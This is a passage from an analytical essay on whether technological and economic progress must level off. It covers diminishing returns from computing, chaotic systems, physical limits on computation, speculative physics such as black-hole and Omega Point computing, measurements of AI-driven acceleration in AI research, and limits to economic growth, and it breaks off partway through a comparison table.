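Thorstad's stronger argument is that better hardware doesn't make machines proportionally more intelligent. The largest number of transistors on a chip grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power rose exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If the ability to do research behaves like this, AI systems will gain the same small amount from each doubling of computing power, and even a β of 0.19 will eventually outweigh those gains.

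Whether progress could stop long before the physical limits depends on how one measures performance. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence is linear on a logarithmic scale. The Elo ratings that chess and Go players use are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in Elo rating is therefore exponential growth in this ratio. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring research ability.

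Twice as many chips can also run twice as many artificial researchers, even if none of them is any smarter, although some of their work will overlap. Thorstad set out to refute the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His evidence therefore counts less against the idea that a large workforce of ordinary intelligence could push technology towards its limits.

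Both sides are extrapolating. Thorstad objects that Chalmers supported a general claim about self-improvement with a single case, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. The same objection applies to a β measured over 43 years of chip-making or a few years of AI software, since the work needed for further progress could rise much more steeply later.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

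For some problems, even an enormous increase in computing makes little difference. One example is finding a secret key by trying every possibility. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The top of Forethought's original range is 33 orders of magnitude more computation, or about 2<sup>110</sup> times as much, which would extend the search by only about 110 bits. A machine that can search all 80-bit keys today could then search all 190-bit keys. Searching all 256-bit keys, a length in common use, would still take it about 10<sup>20</sup> times as long. The same increase could extend a quantum computer's search by about 220 bits, because the number of steps in a quantum search grows only with the square root of the number of possible keys.

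Some methods scale even worse. If a computer has just enough power to test every order in which a salesman could visit 20 cities, increasing that power by the same 33 orders of magnitude would raise the limit to 42 cities. But if the work grows with the cube of a problem's size, the same increase would allow a problem 100 billion times larger.

Better software can sometimes avoid a brute-force search, and how often it can is closely related to the *P versus NP* problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. As of early December 2026, no one had proved whether the two classes are the same. If they are, and the proof provides a practical way to solve NP problems, computers could quickly break most encryption and find any reasonably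 short mathematical proof. Software would then have far more room to improve than most people now assume. Most computer scientists expect the classes to be different, in which case there is no general shortcut for the hardest problems in NP.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) repeats his earlier argument that if P and NP differ, some kinds of problem will always have only approximate solutions, and any improvement will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. That is too strong, because a difference between P and NP would concern the hardest cases as they get larger, and particular cases can be much easier. In 2006, researchers found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points in a computer chip layout and proved it was the shortest, which brute force could never have done. Walsh accepts that AI mostly relies on rules of thumb that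 work well in practice, but adds that these have limits too, because some problems are hard to solve even approximately.

Walsh also mentions undecidable problems, which no computer can solve in general however long it runs. Yampolskiy replies that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

Competition may be a more practical concern. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers agents that try to predict each other's behaviour. The computation this requires often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so an agent's benefit generally grows only with the logarithm of its computing power. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need an overwhelming advantage in computing power to be sure of outwitting its rivals.

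### Weather and other chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days, the forecast stays useful for

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*A*/*ε*) days

where *ε* is the error in the first measurement and *A* is the largest error anyone will accept. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only ten doubling times, or 20 days if *d* is two.

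Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid. Halving the spacing requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so it takes 16 times as much computing. Thirty-three orders of magnitude more computing would allow about 27 halvings, which would shrink a ten-kilometre grid to less than a tenth of a millimetre. If each halving extended the forecast by two days, the total gain would be about 55 days, but achieving it would also require sensors throughout the atmosphere, less than a tenth of a millimetre apart.

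The real gain would be much smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half as wide lasts about 0.63 times as long, so each halving of the grid adds only 0.63 times as much forecast time as the one before. Infinitely many halvings would add only 2.7 times as much as the first. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

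People don't always need a prediction, though. A house that can withstand any storm is useful even if nobody can predict the next storm. Chaos and computational complexity reduce what people can gain from better computers, but they don't stop anyone from building them. Hardware could therefore reach its physical limits while some of its uses barely improved.

### Tasks with a best possible result

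In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers. They proved that neither side can force a win, and their program can never lose. Yampolskiy uses this as an example of a task at which no further improvement is possible, however intelligent the player. Large electric motors are 95 per cent efficient, so they also have little room left for improvement.

Walsh applies a similar idea to intelligence. If each generation of an AI system improves by half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never more than double, even after infinitely many improvements. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, although its terms keep getting smaller.

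The mathematics is right, but the sum grows very slowly. It passes 10 only after more than 12,000 terms, and a system that had added one term every second since the Big Bang would have reached about 41. Progress of this kind would never end, but it would eventually become too slow to notice.

Yampolskiy also suggests that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, so returns might not diminish at all. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, and no reason to think that the limits are far beyond us either. Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too far away to matter in practice.

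Progress might also stop because nature has a finite stock of useful facts, as Sandberg suggested when he described progress as an S-shaped curve. Some stocks have run out, since explorers have found all the continents and chemists have found all the stable elements. But no civilisation could examine every possible combination of known building blocks. A chain of 100 amino acids, a fairly small protein, can have about 10<sup>130</sup> different sequences, which is ten billion times the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman thought anyone could ever process.

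Useful knowledge could level off even if there were always something new to discover. If the quality of proteins for some job followed a bell curve and researchers tested them at random, the best of a million would be about five standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10<sup>120</sup> about 23. Testing 10<sup>114</sup> times as many proteins would therefore get them less than five times as far above the average. An intelligent search would find the better proteins much sooner, and real proteins need not follow a bell curve.

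### Experiments, factories and committees

A fast thinker may still have to wait for slow events. Takahashi argues that using a new physical effect requires experiments, which take as long as the effect does. Simulation can avoid some waiting, but it is usually slower than reality when the unknown is a basic property of matter, because the computer has to work at a finer level of detail than the thing it simulates.

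Thorstad describes a related argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Energy supply, mining and factory construction are likely candidates for the slow tenth.

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) disputed the forecast of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AI to run on clusters of 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. The article argued that making more of an advanced product requires making more of all its components, and that anything people have to approve or build takes a long time. For example, the physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. The article predicted that a robot workforce would take decades at best. That may prove too pessimistic, since by Nesov's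 estimate OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a more moderate case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on earlier work with Kapoor, Narayanan expected the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

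Delays like these would slow progress without stopping it. Even if progress could only speed up tenfold, it would cover Lloyd's 250 years of Moore's law in 25 years. Slow adoption is even less likely to stop progress, because technology can advance in a few laboratories long before most people use it.

Governments and companies could also stop progress deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that several rival companies supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. A permanent halt would be much harder than a slowdown, because everyone able to continue, and all their successors, would have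 to stop.

### How hard is a Dyson swarm?

General arguments about bottlenecks can't settle how long any particular technology would take to develop. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but very little about how difficult specific inventions are. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. She may be right, but that depends on how much work those inventions take.

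Epoch AI proposes precisely defining a technology, stating what AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

In response to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI argues that this isn't necessary. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems could not, the disagreement at least narrows to what smarter systems could do that they can't.

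Another objection is that such distant engineering is guesswork. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and to Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early. It admits to having picked successes. It also praises Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for colonising the universe, though their schedule for taking Mercury apart left out the waste heat. Such work can easily go wrong, but the plan is specific enough for anyone to find the error, whereas nobody can check a forecast of "nanotechnology within two years" in the same way.

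### Is AI research already speeding up?

In 2016 Walsh wrote that people, not the algorithms themselves, had made every improvement to deep learning. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and researchers have begun to measure the effect.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. It was very uncertain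 about this figure but confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The exact figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the steady acceleration appears only when counting models that Anthropic has not released. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

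Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, that later ones seem to speed them up, and that METR's method of testing this has become less reliable.

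The polls and the index could still both be roughly right. A reader discussing an analysis by Kwa gave the example of researchers who spend half their time on work other than programming. If that half can't go any faster, faster programming can at most double their output. By the same arithmetic, making 55 per cent of a process 12 times faster would make the whole process about twice as fast.

Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* show progress speeding up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. This suggests that some of the acceleration came from a new training method aimed at particular kinds of task.

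According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the effect is recent or too small to show up in the index.

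Even a clear doubling of the pace would not prove that research capacity had started to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Hanson argued in 1998 that a single gain in thinking speed produces a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth. A company that gives all its researchers a better assistant might get such a jump and then slow down again as the problems got harder. A speed-up that kept growing as the models improved would be evidence for a feedback loop. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, but a year of data is too little to tell.

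None of these measurements can show how far away the limit is. In the hyperbolic equation, a distant ceiling hardly affects growth until just before progress reaches it, and METR can't determine the present growth rate to within a factor of two. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a ceiling affects growth from the start, but so slightly that a new training method or a larger budget could hide the effect. Google DeepMind's steady trend isn't evidence of a nearby limit either, because ordinary exponential growth looks just as steady.

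METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this. If effective compute had been doubling every three months and now grows twice as fast, it would increase by about 2.4 orders of magnitude in those 12 months, roughly a tenth of the way to the physical limits on Earth.

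## Could exotic or undiscovered physics remove the limits?

The limits on computing, energy and matter follow from known physics. They could fail if known physics has loopholes that nobody has used yet, or if future discoveries overturn the laws behind them.

### Do computers end up as black holes?

Jacob Cannell, who later argued that the brain is close to its limits, took the idea of an endpoint more literally than most. In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Cannell (2011) imagined minds that run on electronic hardware and think a million times faster than people. To them, light would seem to travel at only 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner. If they thought a billion times faster, it would seem to travel at 30 centimetres per second (the post mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher). Such a mind would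 have to be very small for its parts to work together. Cannell therefore expected civilisation to grow inwards, into ever denser hardware, rather than outwards into space.

In the comments, Cannell argued that faster computers have to be denser because signal delays limit their speed. If density keeps rising, a computer eventually reaches the Bekenstein bound and becomes a black hole. In general relativity, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, so Cannell called physical singularities "natural endpoints" of computing technology. He added that practical computers might never get that far.

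A critic replied that this confuses two meanings of "singularity". A black hole might be useful to a civilisation going through a technological singularity, but black holes are not part of the term's meaning. It is also unknown whether black holes contain singularities.

The critic is right about the word, but Cannell's physical argument doesn't depend on it. As far as anyone knows, a computer that keeps getting denser does become a black hole, but that is an argument for a limit. Lloyd's black-hole computer has a finite speed and much less memory than the one-litre laptop, and no answer can come back from the place where the equations give infinity.

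Computers can also become black holes without getting any denser. Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, imagines piling up Nvidia servers that each weigh 130 kilograms. The pile's mass grows in proportion to the number of servers, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number, so a large enough pile must collapse. Roberts estimates that this would take roughly 10<sup>37</sup> servers, but the weight and volume he gives for each one imply about 2 × 10<sup>36</sup>, with a total mass of 150 million Suns. In practice, the servers at the centre would be crushed long before the pile got that big.

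### Is a long trend evidence for unknown physics?

Cannell also asked why acceleration should ever stop. He argued that important events came quickly after the Big Bang, then slowed down, and have been speeding up again on Earth. His formula for their rate was roughly

1/*t* + 1/(*B* − *t*)

where *t* is the time since the Big Bang and *B* is a date in the future when the rate becomes infinite. He thought an end to this pattern would be an unnecessary complication, which Occam's razor counts against. Future civilisations might get round the known limits by creating new universes.

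Other readers objected that the list of important events was arbitrary. The calendar Cannell used included both cave paintings and the formation of the Milky Way. The formula also gives a negative rate of progress just after *B*. Cannell accepted this as a sign that the model breaks down there, which means it can't be used to predict what happens next.

The critic's best argument was about evidence. Compare two hypotheses, one in which the known limits hold and one in which unknown physics removes them. By Bayes' rule,

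new odds = old odds × (probability of the record if unknown physics removes the limits) / (probability of the record if they hold)

Both hypotheses predict the same progress up to now, because computers are still far from the limits. The fraction is therefore about 1, and the record doesn't change the odds. Occam's razor doesn't help Cannell either, because the known laws already imply that the trend will end, and an extra assumption is needed for it to continue.

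The critic also thought the odds were low to begin with, which is harder to establish because undiscovered physics has removed limits before. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have shone for much more than 100 million years, because no energy source known at the time would have lasted longer. He allowed for unknown sources, and nuclear fusion turned out to be one.

New physics has often added limits rather than removing them. Newton's mechanics had no maximum speed. As Borsten and Kim point out, classical physics without gravity also sets no limit on how much information fits into a given space. Twentieth-century discoveries introduced both limits. Physics will probably change again, but that alone is no reason to expect the limits on computing to loosen.

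### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart has developed an inward future like Cannell's into a general theory, the *transcension hypothesis*. He was circulating it by 2002, when Prisco (2002) described one of his papers in a mailing-list post, *Practical Cosmology*. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) recalls first presenting it to an academic audience at a Royal Society conference in 2010.

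In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart proposes that the universe has a few predictable stages among many unpredictable events, just as in biology identical twins go through the same stages of growth but differ in countless details. In one of these predictable stages, every sufficiently advanced civilisation enters "inner space". Messerly (2016), in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, describes this as a move to ever denser, smaller and more efficient uses of space, time, energy and matter, which ends in something like a black hole. Cannell referred to this destination as Smart's "developmental singularity".

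Centauri Dreams reproduces a chart by the philosopher Clément Vidal that supports the case for developing technology at small scales. A metre is about 35 orders of magnitude longer than the Planck length, where known physics stops working, but only 27 orders shorter than the width of the observable universe. There are therefore more scales below ours than above it, but working at smaller scales doesn't provide more resources, since shrinking a computer doesn't give it any more energy.

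The new universes come from a separate speculation by the physicist Lee Smolin, in which each black hole produces a universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes that make many black holes therefore have the most descendants. Smart adds that civilisations might take part in this reproduction. Smolin's theory made at least one testable prediction, that if the constants favour black holes, neutron stars should collapse into them before growing much heavier than two Suns. Astronomers have since measured a neutron star of about 2.35 solar masses, which counts against the theory, although the measurement has a sizeable margin of error. Even if new universes are possible, nothing suggests that their makers could get any energy or answers back from them.

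Smart's main evidence is that we see no sign of intelligent aliens. This appears to conflict with the large number of places where intelligent life could have begun, a problem called the Fermi paradox. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* explains that the transcension hypothesis resolves the paradox without assuming that aliens never existed or destroyed themselves. Cannell made the argument more precise by considering both whether aliens exist and whether advanced civilisations expand or turn inward. We can rule out aliens who expand, because we would see them, and this makes turning inward more likely.

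The reasoning is valid, but how much it supports transcension depends on how likely aliens are to exist. If the chance that aliens exist and the chance that civilisations turn inward both start at 50 per cent, ruling out expanding aliens raises the chance of turning inward to 67 per cent. If the chance that aliens exist starts at 10 per cent instead, the chance of turning inward rises to only 53 per cent. The silence also fits civilisations that die out or stay at home without becoming black holes, so most of this modest support isn't specific to transcension.

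A better test would be to find aliens at different stages of development. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes Smart as expecting young civilisations to produce brief broadcasts or subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. A galaxy-wide civilisation would count strongly against the hypothesis. Signals that regularly stopped at the same stage would support it, although self-destruction could produce the same pattern.

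Smart's hypothesis has to hold for nearly every civilisation. He expects very few to stay in ordinary space, and calls those that do developmental failures. But readers of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* pointed out that even one expanding civilisation could occupy everything the others had ignored. If a million civilisations each had a one-in-a-million chance of expanding, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did.

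Cannell's economic argument for staying at home was that a starship might take hundreds of years to double a civilisation's resources, while better computers could do so in a few. He conceded that space travel makes sense if growth from better computers ends completely, as the endpoint view predicts. Black holes would strengthen the incentive to collect more matter, because doubling a black hole's mass quadruples its memory.

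### Infinite computing at the end of time

Frank Tipler's *Omega Point* is the best-known attempt to get infinite computation in a finite time. It requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. A collapsing universe heats up, so erasing each bit takes more energy. Tipler argued that the energy supply would grow fast enough to compensate if space shrank at different rates in different directions, because the resulting temperature differences could drive engines. Uneven collapse would also help light keep crossing the universe, so its parts could keep working together.

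In a simple version of the argument, the temperature and the energy released both double each time the remaining time halves. Each halving then allows as many erasures as the one before. There are infinitely many halvings before the end, so the total number of erasures is infinite, and the inhabitants would experience endless time while an outside clock measured only a moment.

The infinity depends on unknown physics. Present theories stop working about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds before the end, and the remaining time falls from one second to that value in only 144 halvings. On these assumptions, known physics allows 144 equal batches of erasures in that time, however large each batch is.

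The collapse now looks unlikely. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and if the *dark energy* responsible stays constant, the universe will expand for ever. Tipler later argued that life would annihilate ordinary matter in a way that cancels the dark energy and starts the collapse. His argument depends on his own theory of dark energy, which few physicists support.

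In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large survey of galaxies, found hints that dark energy is weakening. For the universe to collapse, dark energy would have to become negative, not just weaken, unless space curves back on itself. Tipler's scenario would also require the collapse to happen in a particular way.

### Gaining time by travelling

Relativity offers another way to get a long computation done in a short time. A traveller who returns from a trip on a fast spaceship has aged less than the people who stayed home, so a computer left running at home can do more work than it could in the time that passes on the ship. Borsten and Kim call the ratio of the computer's time to the traveller's time the *time advantage*, α.

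In flat space, where gravity plays no part, they found that

ln α ≤ π*T*τ

Here τ is the time that passes for the traveller and *T* is the highest temperature the traveller can survive. The formula uses units in which the speed of light, ħ and Boltzmann's constant all equal 1. It includes temperature because of the *Unruh effect*, a result of quantum field theory in which an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, at a temperature proportional to the acceleration. A traveller who accelerates too hard therefore burns up.

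The traveller needs a minimum time to multiply the advantage by about 2.7, and that minimum halves if the traveller can withstand twice the temperature. An infinite advantage would require either infinite time or infinite heat resistance.

The derivation compares two routes between the same meeting points. The traveller accelerates steadily, while the computer coasts. Their formula for the advantage simplifies to

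α = sinh(π*T*τ)/(π*T*τ)

where sinh *y* is half of e<sup>*y*</sup> − e<sup>−*y*</sup>. For long trips the advantage grows almost exponentially, which is why the bound concerns its logarithm.

The bound is extremely loose for ordinary travellers. At room temperature, it allows the advantage to grow 2.7-fold every 8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds, but growth that fast would take an acceleration more than 10<sup>21</sup> times Earth's gravity. While a traveller accelerated at Earth's gravity for 20 years, the computer could run for 30,000 years, about 1,500 times as long. The Unruh temperature at that acceleration would be only 4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> kelvin.

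Energy is a much bigger problem than heat. In the computer's frame of reference, that traveller would have to leave and return with about 15,000 times the energy contained in the ship's own mass. The trip also adds no computing, since the computer still takes 30,000 years and uses the same energy.

A mind running as software could get the same advantage by switching itself off until the answer was ready. Borsten and Kim exclude observers made purely of information, because such an observer could travel to a mirror and back as a light signal with no time passing for it. A finite time advantage therefore does little to weaken the limits on what a civilisation can compute.

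### Can curved spacetime provide unlimited time?

Unlike a finite advantage, an infinite one would allow some computations that no ordinary computer can perform. For example, no ordinary program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. Running a program settles the question if it stops, but if it keeps going, there is no general way to know how long to wait.

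General relativity seems to allow a way to find out whether any given program ever stops. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, a computer can travel along a path on which its own clock runs for ever, while an observer can receive signals from the whole path within a finite time. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if it stops. If the observer has received nothing by a certain moment, the program never stops.

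One such spacetime is *anti-de Sitter space*, which has a negative cosmological constant, whereas our accelerating universe appears to have a positive one. The computer accelerates outwards and reaches the edge of space after infinite time on its own clock but finite time on the observer's. Borsten and Kim found that the Unruh effect spoils this scheme too. Even if the temperature the computer encounters is low, over infinite time a particle with enough energy to destroy it will eventually hit it. The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the ratio of the energy it can withstand to the temperature, but remains finite. This limit has the same form as the one in flat space.

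In another scheme, the observer falls into a rotating black hole while the computer stays outside and sends its results in after them. In the idealised equations, the observer receives signals from the outside universe's entire infinite future before reaching a second, inner horizon. But this needs a black hole that lasts for ever, and real ones should slowly evaporate. One with the mass of the Sun would last about 10<sup>67</sup> years.

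A civilisation could keep the black hole from shrinking by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature, but this radiation would eventually destroy the computer, as in anti-de Sitter space. Alternatively, the black hole might carry some kind of charge that prevents it from evaporating completely. Borsten and Kim rule this out using *swampland conjectures*, unproved proposals about what any theory of quantum gravity must be like.

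Borsten and Kim's result is weaker for black holes than for flat space. An observer who falls in fast enough can gain an arbitrarily large advantage per second of their own time, so a single fall can break the bound. Borsten and Kim restore the bound by averaging over a long period, which requires the observer to repeat the fall. They then cite another proposed principle of quantum gravity, that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. The observer could then fall in only once, and could never report the answer to anyone outside.

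Other arrangements help less. If the observer travels in a circle, the advantage depends on the acceleration and the size of the circle but doesn't grow with time. In a universe with constant dark energy and almost no matter, which ours seems to be approaching, the advantage eventually levels off. With an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, it would level off at a factor of about 18 billion, after a journey much longer than the present age of the universe.

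In a closed universe, a traveller could circle back to the starting point without accelerating, which would avoid the Unruh effect. But the finite size of space changes the energy of the vacuum through the Casimir effect. A traveller approaching the speed of light would experience this energy as an increasingly violent flow of momentum. Extra matter could cancel the flow, but the traveller would then risk colliding with that matter.

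Borsten and Kim also considered exotic kinds of memory. A computer might store more information if many more species of particle existed, or if it could record a number with unlimited precision in the value of a field. Further swampland conjectures would prevent a computer from using extra species this way. To rule out unlimited precision, Borsten and Kim had to propose a new limit on how precisely anyone could measure the field. These arguments show what would have to be true for the Bekenstein bound to hold, and are not independent evidence for it.

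An unlimited computation would also need unlimited resources. A computer running forever on finite energy would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and with finite memory it would eventually repeat an earlier state. So Borsten and Kim's results are only one of several reasons to doubt these schemes.

### Which limits would be hardest to break?

The limits differ greatly in how much of established physics would have to be wrong for them to fail. The table lists the most secure limits first.

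| Limit | What could make it fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | A failure of relativity, which would probably also let effects come before their causes |
| Erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat on average | A failure of the second law of thermodynamics |
| A region of given size and energy holds finite information | A failure of quantum field theory where gravity is weak, or of black-hole theory where it is strong |
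| Nobody can see the result of an infinite computation | Black holes that never evaporate, and a computer that survives and has the resources to run for ever |
| A civilisation can erase at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits | Dark energy that fades away |
| One kilogram performs about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second | Forces inside a computer that can be much stronger than Lloyd's estimate assumes |

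The last two could fail without overturning any well-tested law. Lloyd's figure could rise if engineers found forces strong enough for Jordan's designs. The limit on total erasures depends on whether dark energy fades over time, which astronomers are still measuring. If it faded to nothing, the sky could keep cooling towards absolute zero, and a given amount of energy could erase more and more bits. The total might then have no upper limit, although a computer would have to work ever more slowly as it cooled.

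Neither change would let a civilisation collect resources faster than light or erase information without releasing heat. Most schemes for infinite computing are also subject to these two limits, and are meant to gain more time instead.

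## What would happen to economic growth once technology stopped improving?

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculated that after 8,200 years of such growth the world economy would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

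An economy that doubled every year would reach an absurd size in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in about 20. Karnofsky concludes that growth will fade, speed up until it reaches its limits, or end in collapse.

### How much value can an atom hold?

The calculation assumes a limit on the value people can get from a given amount of matter. Without that limit, the number of atoms would be irrelevant. Karnofsky admits in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, that somebody might discover an experience the market values at 10<sup>71</sup> times today's annual world output. If one person paid full price for it, the economy would be that large.

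To show how strange that would be, Karnofsky imagines a single second of bliss worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, then a whole year of such seconds, and then as many people living such a year as there are atoms in the galaxy. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach this level in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years, everyone's year would have to be 20 billion times better. He sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last that long, though he doesn't call this argument a proof.

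If economic output grew at 2 per cent a year, raising its ceiling tenfold would allow only 116 more years of growth. A million years of growth at that rate would require a ceiling about 8,600 orders of magnitude above today's output.

Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth*, argues that people pay for the actual state of a thing, such as a particular song, and not for the number of other states it could have been in. This answers the suggestion that value could keep growing because it depends on how people arrange atoms rather than on how many they have. There are far more possible arrangements than atoms, and even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding's answer seems right, because a larger set of possible songs is worth more only if someone finds better ones in it, and better songs get harder to find.

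### Can output grow when energy use doesn't?

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy expects growth to end much earlier. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year, with roughly 2 percentage points coming from using more energy and 1 from getting more value out of each unit of energy. Waste heat alone means that energy use on Earth has to level off within a few centuries. Murphy thinks most devices have less than a tenfold gain in efficiency left, and even a full tenfold gain would take only about 230 years at 1 per cent a year. Growth would then have to come from activities that use few physical resources, such as counselling, gambling and trading fine art.

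If non-physical activities made up half the economy when physical growth stopped, and total output kept rising tenfold every century, physical goods would account for 5 per cent of spending after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food and energy would be almost free. Murphy finds this ludicrous, because everyone needs them and nobody could produce more of them. One person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods can't fall below some minimum share of spending, and that the whole economy stops growing when they reach it. With a minimum of 25 per cent, output could double once more, which would take 30 years. With a minimum of 1 per cent, it could grow 50-fold over 170 years.

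Murphy's tenfold limit doesn't apply to computing. AI chips are about seven orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, so the amount of computing could keep growing at his rate for 700 years on a fixed supply of energy.

Economists have also attacked the argument about prices. Murphy first made it in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), a dinner conversation with an economics professor that he reconstructed from memory. The economist Noah Smith replied on Noahpinion that air is essential and finite, yet it is nearly free and nobody has cornered the market. Anyone who tried would drive up the price until they had to give up. But air is free because there is more than enough of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows, for computing capacity, that a fixed stock earns a permanent rent only if the limit restricts what people can do. In the world Murphy describes,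 the limit on energy does restrict them.

Hanson has a better reply in *Murphy on Growth Limits*. Let *E* be energy, *N* everything else and *U* people's welfare, with

*U* = *E*<sup>*a*</sup>*N*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas form. In a competitive market, energy then accounts for a fraction *a* of all income, however large *N* becomes. If *a* is 10 per cent and *N* doubles while *E* stays fixed, welfare rises by 87 per cent. Energy becomes more expensive relative to everything else, but people have as much of it as before and twice as much of everything else. This is real growth, although Murphy dismissed it as inflation in the dinner conversation.

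Hanson's formula does assume that other goods can always make up for scarce energy. If they are poor substitutes, a more suitable formula is

*U* = 1/[*a*/*E* + (1 − *a*)/*N*]

The table compares the two, starting with *E* and *N* both equal to 1 and keeping *E* fixed.

| Growth in everything else | Welfare, Cobb–Douglas | Energy's share of income | Welfare, poor substitutes | Energy's share of income |
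|---|---|---|---|---|
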